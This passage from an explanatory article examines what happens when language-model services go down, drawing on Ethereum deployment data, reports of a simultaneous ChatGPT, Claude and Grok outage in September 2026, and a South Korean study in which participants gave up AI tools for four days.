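Wu compared the outages with releases of new trading programs on Ethereum. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a program was 33 percent lower than usual. It was 34 percent lower two days later, then appeared to rebound the day after that. Over the four days, the total was about 15 percent below normal, with a confidence interval from 31 percent to almost zero. Two common kinds of trading by existing programs continued at the usual rate, since a program that has to act within milliseconds can't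 wait for a language model's answer.

The missing releases suggest that many developers waited for their model to come back. The blockchain doesn't record whether the others switched models, wrote the code themselves or had never used AI. These developers are also unusual, and a two-day delay may matter less to them than to a hospital or a newspaper.

Switching providers would not have helped everyone on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, failed at overlapping times. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that such overlap is unusual. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, also had problems and blamed them on the failures at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Those reports were complaints to an outage-tracking site, so they indicate how many people noticed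 the outage but not how much work stopped.

If three suppliers were each unavailable 5 percent of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for only about an hour a year. Suppliers that share infrastructure can fail together more often than that. SpaceXAI traced its outage to a computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners", but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that no common cause had been publicly confirmed. A failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025.

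The four-day study in South Korea comes closer to withdrawing the whole technology, because participants had to give up every language model. They postponed or dropped some tasks and did others more slowly or to a lower standard. One participant said she wouldn't have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due, and an English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime.

Without a model, participants also sometimes had to ask colleagues questions, though they were reluctant to bother them. Two found people more helpful than the chatbot. Participants knew they would have their models back within days, so they had little reason to relearn a skill or find a permanent replacement. One participant told Oh and colleagues that people would have talked to each other more if the study had lasted a year.
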